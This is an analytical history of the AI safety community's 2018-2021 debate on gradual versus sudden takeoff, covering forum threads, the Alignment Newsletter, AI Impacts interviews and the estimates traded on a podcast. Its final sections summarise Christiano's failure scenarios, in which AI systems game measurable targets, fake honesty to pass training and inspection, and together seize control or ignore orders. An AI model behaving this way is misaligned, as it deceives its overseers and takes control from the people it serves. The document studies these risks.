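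The vote is weak evidence that readers agreed with Christiano's post. First place went to a post by two MIRI researchers, and second and third to posts by Yudkowsky, including *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, so the same voters were rewarding writers on both sides of the takeoff dispute. In the written reviews, one reader praised Christiano for being charitable to his opponents and making mutual understanding easier, but found that his claims read more like opinions. This reviewer also advised against putting the post in a "best of" collection because it came from the middle of a conversation. Another wrote that it had moved them quite strongly towards continuous takeoff, "from a position of ignorance". Readers like this second reviewer help explain how the assumption spread. People without an opinion tend to adopt the conclusion of the most prominent recent text they read, so the field can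 change without anyone in the older camp being persuaded.

### The missing rebuttal

In 2019, fourteen months after Christiano and AI Impacts published on takeoff speeds, a user called SoerenMind complained on LessWrong that no established researcher had written a reply longer than a comment. SoerenMind wrote that the longer this went on, the less weight the fact that some people believed in fast takeoff deserved. The thread, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, is the best record of what people who expected a fast takeoff thought at the time.

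Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI, which had decided in late 2018 to keep most of its new research private. He said that the staff had not had time to set out their views, which had many parts, and that nobody should read their silence as agreement. He also did not want other people to stop working on the question while waiting for Yudkowsky to write something.

The thread also contains some quick comments Yudkowsky had made on Grace's page. He was grateful for the page and thought it had raised the level of the debate a lot, but he said many steps needed spelling out. He did not see how "evolution wasn't trying to produce scientific ability" answered the observation that our ancestors got better at science very quickly. He could imagine one detailed argument behind the remark, but did not know whether Grace had it in mind.

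Nate Soares, MIRI's director, rejected the other side's label for his view, "discontinuity", because he said people usually used it for a misreading of his position. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, each with its own learning curve, and some of those curves to be extremely steep just after the system starts working. A search engine, for example, improves enormously between not working at all and working a little. He pointed out that AlphaZero's learning curve had no great jumps, but that its makers had rebuilt the earlier design and the new system was on a steeper curve. He thought a new system of this sort might one day overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon.

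Grace replied that this was what she usually meant by a discontinuity, one system doing much better than the previous one. She thought a jump during training would not matter unless it made the finished system much better than its predecessor. The exchange cleared up a misunderstanding about terms, but the two still disagreed about whether new systems will be that much better than old ones.

The longest reply came from a commenter who had no strong commitment to fast takeoff but hadn't found the arguments against it wholly convincing. The commenter imagined copying a twelve-year-old's mind many times and giving the copies a thousand years to read the internet and produce something useful. They would probably fail. Copies of the same person at nineteen might also fail, but they would have some chance of doing extremely well. The commenter saw no obvious reason why the results should improve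 gradually between those ages. Perhaps at some point the copies become mature enough to divide up the work sensibly and revise their own plans, and their success follows from that. This is a more specific version of the idea that understanding comes suddenly, which Christiano had said least about. The commenter more or less admitted that it was purely a thought experiment.

SoerenMind read the earlier discussions that people recommended and found mostly clarifications, disputes over terms, and intuitions without arguments. Another participant basically believed the case for a continuous takeoff but had not fully adopted it because many people still disagreed. Someone in that position can come to accept the gradual view without seeing new evidence for it, because each year they have less reason to defer to people who disagree but do not explain why.

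### Splitting the question

One commenter on Christiano's post proposed asking separately how big a lead a team needs for a decisive strategic advantage and how much time people have to solve hard alignment problems. Both can be measured in calendar time or in doublings of the economy. For example, someone may expect rapid growth in which a small lead is decisive but AI is easy to control. That leaves little calendar time but plenty of progress in which to solve the safety problem. Someone else may expect a sudden runaway many decades from now, in which case a lead is decisive but there is still a long time to prepare. Christiano found the division useful and wanted to split the second question further, since different dangers have different deadlines.

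In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a takeoff without any jump could still give one group a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* described a soft takeoff as roughly the industrial revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At that speed, a country's thirty-year lead in industrial technology would correspond to an AI developer's lead of between four months and three years. Leads of a few months between competing laboratories are not unusual.

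A commenter in the rebuttals thread reached a similar conclusion from the shape of the curve. Developers do not release a new system every day. Suppose one project is two months ahead and everyone is moving along the same smooth curve:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a two-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 1 week | about 400 times |

No row of the table contains a discontinuity, but in the last row the runner-up is too far behind to matter. The table doesn't show whether the leader would keep its lead. Rivals can hire away staff, steal designs or buy access, and a leader that sells its systems to grow also makes its secrets more likely to leak. Kokotajlo decided a few months later that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. He advised against including the post in LessWrong's review of 2019 and offered an improved version. The general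 point still holds, though. Anyone who relied on gradual takeoff to rule out a takeover by one project needed a further argument about how quickly competitors catch up.

In December 2020 he criticised Christiano's use of world output to measure takeoff. He argued that safety planning should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that world output is only loosely connected to it. AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but the two might come from different abilities and after different delays. A technology that could transform the economy may take years to spread through it, while a misaligned, power-seeking system would only have to neutralise its opponents.

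His historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thought it was already fairly clear by then whose empires would shape the world. But world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching only for faster growth would have noticed the change about 150 years too late. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, since other cases might support a different conclusion.

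One reader added support from economics. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarising research on inventions such as the steam engine, the dynamo and the computer, had found that a major new technology can at first reduce output because firms have to reorganise around it. Kokotajlo put this case to Christiano, who was not convinced. Christiano expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so that companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions arrived. He also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously.

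Neither could settle which would come first, and Kokotajlo did not claim to. He thought his uncertainty was enough to count against the measure, because a good measure of takeoff shouldn't depend on two loosely related events happening together. He seems right that output is a poor warning sign, but it may still be a good way to get two people to state their disagreement, which is why Christiano introduced it.

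### Had the case for AI risk changed?

While some forum users refined the definitions, others asked whether dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities also meant dropping the original reasons for worry. Adamczewski had argued in 2019 that the prominent arguments now differed from those in *Superintelligence*. Besides Christiano and Grace's gradual version of misalignment, people cited dangers unrelated to alignment: misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. He found that the newer arguments had generally been worked out in less detail than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on AI.

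One reader suggested another explanation for the change, that people worried about misuse had existed all along and the community had expanded to include them. The same reader noted that the old and new concerns do not divide neatly by takeoff speed. Early LessWrong writers worried about whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, which is a problem at any speed, and the more recent fear of arms races depends on people expecting sudden gains from being first. Another reader guessed that the essay had circulated privately and drawn many comments before it was published, and felt discouraged from adding any in public. If private circulation was common, the forums recorded only part of what researchers were saying to each other.

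On the Alignment Forum in 2020, Sammy Martin replied to the general thesis, and in particular to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said in an interview that the newer arguments shared little with the old ones except their conclusion. Martin thought people had only become less confident in one part of the old case, the jump.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had shown that once AI is better than humans at everything relevant, recursive self-improvement will make progress very fast. That does not tell us what happens before that point. A discontinuity requires the additional claim that self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible, as a nuclear chain reaction does when there is enough material. Christiano denied only this additional claim. He could accept that a superhuman AI in a world without any other AI would improve itself explosively, while expecting that other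 AI would already exist by the time a superhuman one was built.

To show the difference, Martin added a smooth curve to Bostrom's diagram of takeoff. It steepens steadily before the human level and is about as steep as Bostrom's afterwards. On the same assumptions about how hard AI research is, the smooth curve reaches the human level earlier, because AI has been helping with the research for longer.

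Martin traced the remaining dispute to different ideas of what AGI would be like. To do original research, an AI would need abilities such as understanding language, learning cumulatively, finding new kinds of action and managing its own thinking. Christiano expected a system with all but one of the necessary abilities to be fairly capable, while MIRI expected it to be much less so. Martin leaned towards Christiano's view but didn't know how seriously to take his own intuition.

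Martin's account of the history of the argument was more accurate than MacAskill's. The claim about superhuman AI improving itself appears in both versions, and Christiano never gave it up. But a fall in confidence can matter as much as a change of assumptions when so much depends on the assumption. Someone whose credence in a discontinuous jump falls from 80% to 30% must consider the route to catastrophe in *Superintelligence* much less likely, and has to find another or worry less. The assumption also mattered in Martin's own essay, where he thought that schemes in which weaker AIs supervise slightly stronger ones would probably fail across a discontinuity but could work in a continuous takeoff, even a very quick one.

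### Who had actually changed their minds

Another discussion in 2020 concerned the epistemology of AI risk. The Oxford economist Philip Trammell had argued that agreement among the people who know the arguments best may be weak evidence that they are right, because people who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading. If half of a thousand readers drop out at each of three rounds, the 125 who remain will all be believers, even though each round convinced only half its readers. A commenter objected that those who stay eventually hear the weaker arguments and the counterarguments too, and may end up better informed than those who left early.

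Another participant, who doubted the traditional case for AI risk, remarked that researchers seemed to have become more optimistic, "since more people appear to accept continuous takeoff". This person expected gradual progress to bring warning shots, which would set a precedent for safety. Others asked what would happen after a warning shot, and whether anyone could detect a deceptive system in a fast-changing, competitive world.

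The evidence for the remark was thin. Its author called it an impression and mentioned conversations with researchers, many of whom doubted that one project would leap ahead of everyone. The author also cited a handful of AI Impacts interviews with sceptics, and conceded that some researchers still thought a fast takeoff likely. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, suspected that much of the shift came from new people writing, not from people changing their minds. The author answered that this still counted against the old arguments, since newcomers would have repeated them if they had found them convincing. That doesn't follow, because restating a book does little for a career and, as another participant observed, newcomers may choose topics on which they can make progress or get funding.

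Trammell's filter could also distort any count of gradualists. People who decide that gradual takeoff makes AI safe have little reason to keep posting about AI risk, so the gradualists who remain on the forums are mostly those who still think AI is dangerous.

Then there was the trouble with the word. In early 2020, Matthew Barnett compiled the definitions of takeoff in circulation, because people who argued for a slow or a fast one often turned out to mean something he had not expected. The four here differ in what they measure:

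| Source of the definition | When a takeoff counts as slow or gradual |
|---|---|
| Bostrom | It lasts decades or centuries |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one |
| Martin | Progress follows a single growth pattern, however steep |
| Kokotajlo | The run-up to the point of no return has warning shots, varied AI systems, awareness of the risk, several competing powers and general upheaval |

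Bostrom would not call a smooth five-year takeoff slow, Christiano might, and Martin would call it continuous. Kokotajlo described a case in which companies take years to deploy new AI, so economic output has barely changed by the time people lose control, even though everyone saw the danger coming. He would call that takeoff slow, but it would not count as slow by Christiano's test.

Loose use of "slow" and "continuous" made agreement look wider than it was. The AISafety.com Reading Group, which discussed Christiano's essay soon after it came out, complained that he did not separate the speed of takeoff, its smoothness, and whether one project pulls ahead. A LessWrong user warned that by "slow takeoff" Christiano meant something like an even faster takeoff without a sharp discontinuity. A believer in an intelligence explosion could therefore accept "continuous takeoff" and give up very little,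 especially in the loose sense in which any curve is continuous if you look closely enough. One of Martin's readers imagined a program gaining total power within a millisecond, and someone afterwards insisting that the improvement had been continuous, only very fast. The reader asked what evidence could settle the matter.

By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if the economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The forums showed much less sign of agreement on anything that specific. Christiano expected annual growth to take years to rise from 50% to 100%. SoerenMind, who had started the search for rebuttals, thought many people on LessWrong would disagree with Christiano about that, but wasn't sure.

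## The Alignment Newsletter and the AI Impacts interviews, 2018–2020

Most people interested in AI safety did not have time to follow every forum thread about takeoff. From April 2018, they could read the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly email in which Rohin Shah described new work in the field and gave his opinion of it. Shah, a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, came to think a gradual takeoff much more likely than a sudden one.

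### How the newsletter worked

Shah sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test reader. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) reports that a year later it had 889 subscribers, about half of whom opened each issue. Shah guessed that only 100 to 200 of the subscribers could be safety researchers. To see who the others were, he looked up 25 random subscribers. Four came from the community concerned with existential risk (catastrophes that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), and six were researchers with no visible interest in the subject.

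The newsletter kept gaining subscribers. Shah counted 2,443 in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), and there were over 2,600 by March 2022, according to the *Alignment Newsletter* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

A typical item had a summary followed by a separately labelled opinion. Shah wanted the longer summaries to be good enough that most readers could skip the original. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because researchers tend to believe their own ideas are important, and someone who did not do the work can correct for that. He also put every item into a public spreadsheet, and suggested that readers think of him mainly as its maintainer and of the weekly email as a list of changes to it. Anyone starting a literature review could search the spreadsheet by topic and find Shah's opinion next to the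 summary, long after the email had gone out.

CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the newsletter now had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and a formal application process. But by 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah wrote most of the newsletter himself. His views had settled soon after the first year, and he had become more selective, choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers that other researchers would pick quite a different set.

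The newsletter also favoured the gradual view because it could only summarise what people published. Christiano and Grace had written long public arguments, and MIRI had published no full reply. Shah also admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, because he found it hard to understand. A subscriber who read every issue would therefore have learned much more about the gradual view than about the opposing one, even if Shah had been neutral.

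### Five optimists

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers about why AI might turn out well: Christiano, Hanson, Shah, the safety researcher Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, summarized the common themes in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020). She wrote that she and her colleagues had looked for prominent people who were relatively optimistic about the safe development of advanced AI.

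Bergal wrote that all five "seemed to believe in non-discontinuous takeoff". Her notes support this for Christiano, with a link to *Takeoff speeds*, and for Shah, Gleave and Hanson, with quotes from their interviews. She quoted nothing from Davis on the point, so the claim about him rests on her impression.

Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress in AI. He thought progress was coming from more computation rather than fundamental insights. He also expected companies to solve narrow versions of the safety problems while developing useful products. For example, developers had begun to notice how little they could specify in a hand-written reward function, and work on systems that learn by imitation had increased. But he worried that AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he trusted fields such as aeronautical engineering more to build reliable systems.

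Hanson repeated his doubts about a sudden, concentrated takeoff, which he thought was possible but less likely than many people believed. He said more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the scenario over time, and he had not heard as many new reasons for working on the problem early. He doubted one replacement argument, in which AI is an agent too clever for its human principal to control.

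Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. The 10% refers to lost value, not the probability of catastrophe. He said that many machine-learning researchers expect to try a lot of things and find that something works, and that optimists and pessimists probably disagree mainly about whether this is right. He expected to learn more from stronger systems, and would become more worried if, for instance, one attempted a treacherous turn that fell short of catastrophe.

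Hanson and Shah both rejected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but they disagreed about much of what a safety researcher would want to plan for. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably centuries away, while Shah gave it roughly a 50% chance of arriving within two decades.

Their agreement is also very weak evidence of what the field believed, because AI Impacts chose them for their optimism, and Bergal found that optimism often came from expecting gradual development. If half of all safety researchers expected a gradual takeoff, and 60% of them were optimists, compared with 10% of those who expected a jump, then six in seven optimists would expect a gradual takeoff. Five optimists picked at random would all expect one about 46% of the time, even though the field was evenly split. The actual interviewees were not a random sample of optimists either, since they included Hanson and Christiano,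 the two best-known defenders of the gradual view.

Bergal was struck that little of the interviewees' optimism depended on technical knowledge of safety. They relied on claims about how AI is developed, for example that researchers will stop and fix a broken system rather than patch it and carry on, or that AI advances through many small improvements. She thought economists, sociologists or neuroscientists might be better placed to judge such claims than the safety researchers she would normally defer to. This is a good reason to give the interviewees' expertise less weight on this question, but it applies equally to safety researchers who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

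### Shah's 90% and 70%

*Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), published by AI Impacts, contains the most quoted number of the interview series. When Bergal asked how likely it was that things would go well by default, Shah said 80 to 90%, then 90%, and then complained that 90% felt far too confident. The summary above the transcript narrows the estimate to an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists do nothing more about it. Longtermists, who include many people working on AI safety, give great moral weight to the long-run future. The estimate excludes other existential risks from AI, and Shah had not adjusted it for what other researchers believed.

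Gradual takeoff was Shah's biggest reason for optimism. He expected warning shots before any failure that could cause extinction, and expected researchers to learn from them. Others thought developers would fix only the surface problem, redeploy the system and hope that was enough. Shah answered that when people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly, a great deal of research on the problem followed.

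The interviewers pressed Shah on deception, since a system that hides its faults might give no useful warning. He agreed that a path to extinction would almost certainly involve deception, but said he would be very surprised if nobody had seen an earlier system deceive people in a less dangerous setting. He conceded that people might mistake such a case for an ordinary error, and said he had no particular argument against that possibility. His optimism therefore depends on the warning arriving in time and on people recognising it.

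He used "gradual" to mean a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four. In a sudden takeoff, with AI going from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he thought the chance of doom was about 70%, maybe more. He endorsed this number even less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world.

Shah devoted a special issue of the newsletter to four of the interviews, including his own, and added his opinion after each summary. He agreed with almost everything Hanson said, with the important exception that he expected a jump in the number of tasks at which AI beats people. He thought humans can pick up so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from culture, and that almost every task requires these abilities at close to the human level. He therefore expected AI to start beating people at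 many tasks suddenly once it reached that level. He disliked measuring AI progress by counting tasks, because the count would hardly change until AI was nearly human-level.

This opinion supports fast takeoff more than Shah seems to have intended. Christiano's second premise is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact. The number of tasks AI can do well tracks its impact more closely than any underlying ability does. If that number rises sharply near the human level, the premise is doubtful, even if the underlying abilities improve smoothly. Christiano could still reply that people will use AI for parts of tasks well before it can do whole tasks.

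### "Without much response"

At the start of 2020 Shah published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which links to more than 300 articles and has a short and a long version. In the short version he wrote that two posts from February 2018, one by Christiano and one by AI Impacts, had argued forcefully for continuous takeoff "without much response", and added in brackets that many researchers did not agree with them. In the long version he wrote that there had been no compelling response so far, but that this did not mean researchers agreed.

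Anyone who had read the forum threads could check whether there had been "not much response", but "no compelling response" is a judgement about quality that a MIRI researcher might have disputed. Both phrases describe the published arguments, not what researchers believed. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two and conclude that the field had accepted continuous takeoff, a reading Shah had explicitly warned against.

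He tried to limit his own influence in other ways. He left out authors' names so that readers could judge the ideas without relying on their trust in particular people. He included several arguments for a discontinuity, although he guessed that they were not the ones MIRI would make:

| Argument for a jump | Shah's treatment of it |
|---|---|
| AI may need one correct architecture, and progress will leap when someone finds it | Birds and primates evolved different neural architectures, and both work well |
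| AIs could merge their goals and cooperate far better than people in a company can | He gave no reply |
| Culture let humans become dominant quickly, and AI may do the same once it can learn socially | Language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could arguably already process culture, without any jump |

The reply about GPT-2 is weak because social learning may only become powerful above a certain level of accuracy, as in the simulation of copying that Ngo later used. A system that does it badly would then tell us little about what happens at that level. Shah also thought that the growing importance of computing power favoured a continuous takeoff, because people add computing power more steadily than insights.

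He then questioned how researchers framed the dispute. Since the main issue was whether people could respond to problems in time, he suggested measuring takeoff speed by how much work they could do during it. A two-year takeoff might allow more work than a five-year one if researchers in the two-year case had AI systems that made their work ten times faster.

In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk based on the review, Shah said there was "a lot of disagreement" about discontinuities. He told his audience that many research agendas make sense only in some possible worlds, so a researcher who decides that a world is unlikely may have to switch agendas. A belief about takeoff could become a working assumption in this way. A researcher can't easily plan a project for both slow and fast takeoff, and one who leans only modestly toward either may spend several years on work that assumes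 it.

### The numbers in the 2020 podcast

In April 2020 Shah discussed the review with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute published the transcript as *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Shah called the continuity of takeoff "probably the most important contested question in AI alignment right now". He said the two February 2018 posts had made him think a continuous takeoff was more likely, and that it was sad he had seen so little defence of the other side since.

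Near the end, the host, Lucas Perry, asked Shah and Shlegeris how likely a gradual takeoff was. Shah gave lower probabilities for later AGI dates, because he thought a jump would require a change in how AI progress happens and that such a change was more likely in the distant future. Shlegeris was surprised that Shah went so low for later dates, and Shah conceded that 80% might be right even if AGI was centuries away. Shlegeris gave about 70% and said he might change his mind if he thought about it for another hour.

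The estimates Shah gave in 2019 and 2020 can be combined to show how much of his optimism depended on gradual takeoff. On the podcast he said that his estimates of the risk, including the 10% chance of catastrophe without longtermist work, assumed a gradual takeoff. If that risk is 10% in a gradual takeoff and 70% in a sudden one, the overall risk comes out as follows:

| When AGI arrives | Shah's chance of gradual takeoff | Overall risk without extra work |
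|---|---|---|
| Within a couple of decades | 95% | 13% |
| In three to five decades | 80% | 22% |
| In centuries | 65–70% | 28–31% |

In the middle row, jumps account for almost two-thirds of the risk, although Shah gave them only a one in five chance. The exact totals mean little, because he barely endorsed the 70% figure. But they show why someone who thought a jump unlikely might still do most of their safety work on that case, and why a small change of opinion about takeoff could greatly change how worried a researcher was.

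Shah also said that he was reporting only his own model. He expected that if someone from MIRI talked to him for five hours, he would assign a higher probability to fast takeoff, and he deliberately left that out of his estimate. He had told AI Impacts much the same in 2019. This is odd, because someone who can predict which way an argument will change their estimate should normally change it already, but Shah said he didn't know how to make the adjustment. Anyone who copied his 95% was therefore using a number that he himself expected to be too high.

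Shlegeris put the total existential risk from AI at 50%, and Shah put it at 5%. Their views on takeoff explain only part of this tenfold difference. Shlegeris said the speed of takeoff was not a very large crux for him, because he expected a high chance of doom even in a gradual takeoff unless researchers found alignment methods that cost developers very little extra. He put the chance that researchers would have such methods in time at about 30%. He was also less confident than Shah that people would coordinate.

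Shah and Shlegeris disagreed about what a gradual takeoff would let researchers test. Shah put great value on trying safety techniques on weaker systems first. Shlegeris replied that some methods for controlling a dog do not work on a human, and that researchers cannot test a solution beforehand if the problem appears only in superhuman systems. Shah thought most of the relevant problems with motivation would already exist in systems as capable as a dog. Shlegeris's objection implies that the extra time with weak AI in a gradual takeoff helps only if weak AI has the same faults as strong AI.

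Shlegeris and Shah mostly agreed on how likely a jump was. Shlegeris argued that researchers were making steady progress by applying fairly ordinary ideas to more data and computing power, so anyone who expected fast takeoff had to assume that another route would reach AGI first. Shah added that researchers had failed to find such a route in 60 years, and that nearly all the new effort was going into deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Even if a new approach did appear, people would quickly make the easy improvements, and progress would become smooth again unless the approach went straight to human level. Shlegeris thought a jump straight to human level was plausible, though he agreed that it sounded insane. He noted that physics had sometimes stalled for decades before an insight that someone could have had much earlier, whereas the successful ideas in machine learning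 had often been around for 20 years.

The podcast is some evidence that the gradual view had spread beyond its original supporters, because Shlegeris worked at MIRI and still thought a gradual takeoff more likely than not. But he was only one employee, his estimate was tentative, and Shah referred in the same conversation to "these MIRI people" who found discontinuous takeoff obvious.

### Reporting the shift or making it

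One reason to think the newsletter mostly reported a shift is that Hanson had held his view for a decade, and Christiano had published his, before Shah sent out the first issue. By his own account, Shah changed his mind because of the posts of February 2018, and his views were still changing a great deal that year, so he did not begin with a campaign for gradual takeoff.

The argument that the newsletter contributed to the shift rests on its reach and on how often Shah's judgement reappeared. He gave his view to AI Impacts in August 2019, summarised that interview in the newsletter, and cited the interviews in his review as evidence that some well-informed people expected AI to go well. The podcast followed the structure of the review, and he said he had partly anchored his risk estimate on the number he gave AI Impacts. A newcomer who came across the interview, the special issue, the review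 and the podcast would have found four sources in agreement, but all four drew heavily on Shah's opinion about takeoff.

Shah had considered this kind of danger in 2019. He wrote that because nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, they might all adopt a belief because it appeared there, and then become too confident in it because everyone else seemed to share it. He was not very worried. He thought readers would forget most individual ideas, so only a big idea that he repeated often could spread this way. His main example was his opposition to the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" of AI safety, and he observed that the paradigm was still quite common among researchers. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a big idea only because others believed it.

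That answer is reasonable for established researchers but leaves out newcomers. Shlegeris, who often talked to newcomers, said on the podcast that they were drastically better informed than two years earlier, and he partly credited the newsletter, along with podcasts and the Alignment Forum. People who learned the subject from these sources would have encountered a detailed case for gradual takeoff and been told, correctly, that the other side had published little in reply. The newsletter probably influenced them more than it did people who already had firm opinions.

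Nobody measured what subscribers believed about takeoff before and after they began reading the newsletter, and Shah had little evidence of its effect. In the first year, he received a comment on its content about once every three or four weeks. He wondered whether the lack of comments meant that he was right or that he was only telling people what they already believed. His best guess was that he was telling them things they hadn't known but agreed with once they read them.

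## Failure scenarios without a sudden jump, 2019–2021

The argument in *Superintelligence* that engineers can't learn from failures depends on a sudden jump, so people who expect a gradual takeoff can't use it. If AI improves in steps, companies have time and a financial reason to fix flawed systems, which is largely why Shah was optimistic. Gradualists who still thought AI was dangerous therefore had to explain why people would leave early faults in place, or why fixing them wouldn't be enough. Between 2019 and 2021 they wrote several scenarios that tried to do this, mostly as forum posts.

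### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, described gradual development more than failure. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that writers on the subject usually imagined a rational agent pursuing goals, an idea that began as a simplified model of human decision-makers. He preferred to look at how people make AI systems and what they use them for.

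Eric Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarize the argument. Research and development consists of tasks that people can automate. Once they automate AI research itself, the technology improves recursively, eventually producing AI services for every kind of task, including developing new services. The ability to develop new services fills the role that other writers expected AGI to fill.

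Sotala (2020), in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defined a service as a system that produces a limited result for some task with limited resources and time. Superhuman translation would count as a service, even though it requires a detailed understanding of history, engineering and science.

Drexler kept Yudkowsky's idea of recursive improvement but spread it across a whole industry instead of placing it inside a single system, which is close to what Hanson had argued in 2008. This also makes a treacherous turn harder to imagine, since a service that finishes its job and stops has nothing to gain by biding its time. But this holds only as long as people stick to limited services. Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and a company may well prefer a system that can run a business for years without asking for instructions. The scenarios of Christiano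 and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, are about a world where people have handed such work to AI.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, published on 17 March 2019, Christiano described the two problems he considered most important if people fail to solve alignment. He thought AI catastrophe would probably not fit the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

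Part I starts from the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Helping him requires understanding what he wants and what Alice would do. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap by letting them search an enormous number of strategies.

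One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the official figure is 600. Extra patrols could prevent 100 burglaries and bring the figure down to 540. The police could also make the reporting form so tedious that only 45% of victims finish it, which would bring the figure down to 450 without preventing any burglaries. A police chief who remembers what the figure is for will choose the patrols, but a program that tries thousands of small changes to police procedure and keeps whatever lowers the figure most will end up with the tedious form. If the town notices and starts surveying households instead, the program will start to find whatever makes people mention fewer burglaries in surveys.

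In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice the problem, improve their measures and ban the worst kinds of manipulation. But as the world gets more complicated, they can no longer do this by reasoning, so they hand the job to systems that themselves work by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems, each optimising some simple goal, resist any large attempt at reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Investors still own very profitable companies on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they are influencing the world.

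There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for some time, and the early signs look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In a later interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not just change course at that point. If they have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that would oppose giving it back, and together these AIs are strong enough to prevent it.

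The early part of Christiano's story is familiar from schools and hospitals that work to targets. The later part is a forecast that depends on two assumptions: AI is very good at gaming measures, and people can't get honest help from AI in spotting it. Christiano made both assumptions by setting the story in a world that had failed at alignment. He also gave a reason why repeated repairs might not lead to a solution, which is that each repair gives the systems a better measure to game, and people can't invent new repairs fast enough to keep up.

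### Systems that fail together

In Part II the danger comes from systems that seek influence. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get more influence. The trainers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that is simply trying to help.

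Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried because many different goals give a system some reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured because training changes systems gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

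Such systems would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they reward the appearance of honesty, whether or not it is real. Inspection works only while the inspectors can outthink the systems they inspect, and once people need AI inspectors, those inspectors might also only seem honest.

In this scenario, influence-seeking systems do useful work and look harmless for years. Occasionally one fails badly; an automated company might disappear with its customers' money, for example. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is, and a remedy would be expensive. Christiano added that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. This is a problem for Shah, who relied on warning shots, because fixing small failures well could remove the warnings without correcting the underlying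 fault.

Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. After that, the influence-seeking systems gain less from behaving well and more from being in a strong position after a collapse. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off the first failures. These make the original shock worse and expose other systems to conditions unlike anything in their training, and those systems fail too. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders one day give an order and find it ignored.

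A gradual takeoff can still end in a sudden loss of control. A LessWrong reviewer recognised Part II as the classic treacherous turn, happening piecemeal in many systems across society instead of in a single superintelligence. Gradual progress would not guarantee a warning in this scenario, since AI capabilities could follow a smooth trend until the week of the collapse. Christiano did not think the basic problems depended on takeoff speed. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected the same problems to arise inside one laboratory, in a scenario closer to the stereotype he had rejected.

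### Hanson's objection

Hanson responded to Christiano within about two months, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He treated the scenarios as an extreme case of what economists call the principal–agent problem. In this problem, a principal, such as a shareholder, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager. The agent has different interests, and the principal can't fully monitor them. The principal ends up worse off than under a perfect arrangement, and the agent's extra benefit is called an agency rent.

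Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If the delegated work is worth 100 and the principal loses 10, then work worth 1,000 loses 100, and the principal's gain rises from 90 to 900. To end up worse off than before, the principal would have to lose more than 91% of the 1,000. Hanson understood Christiano to be predicting even more extreme losses, large enough for an apocalypse, and saw no support for this in the large economic literature on agency failures. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent.

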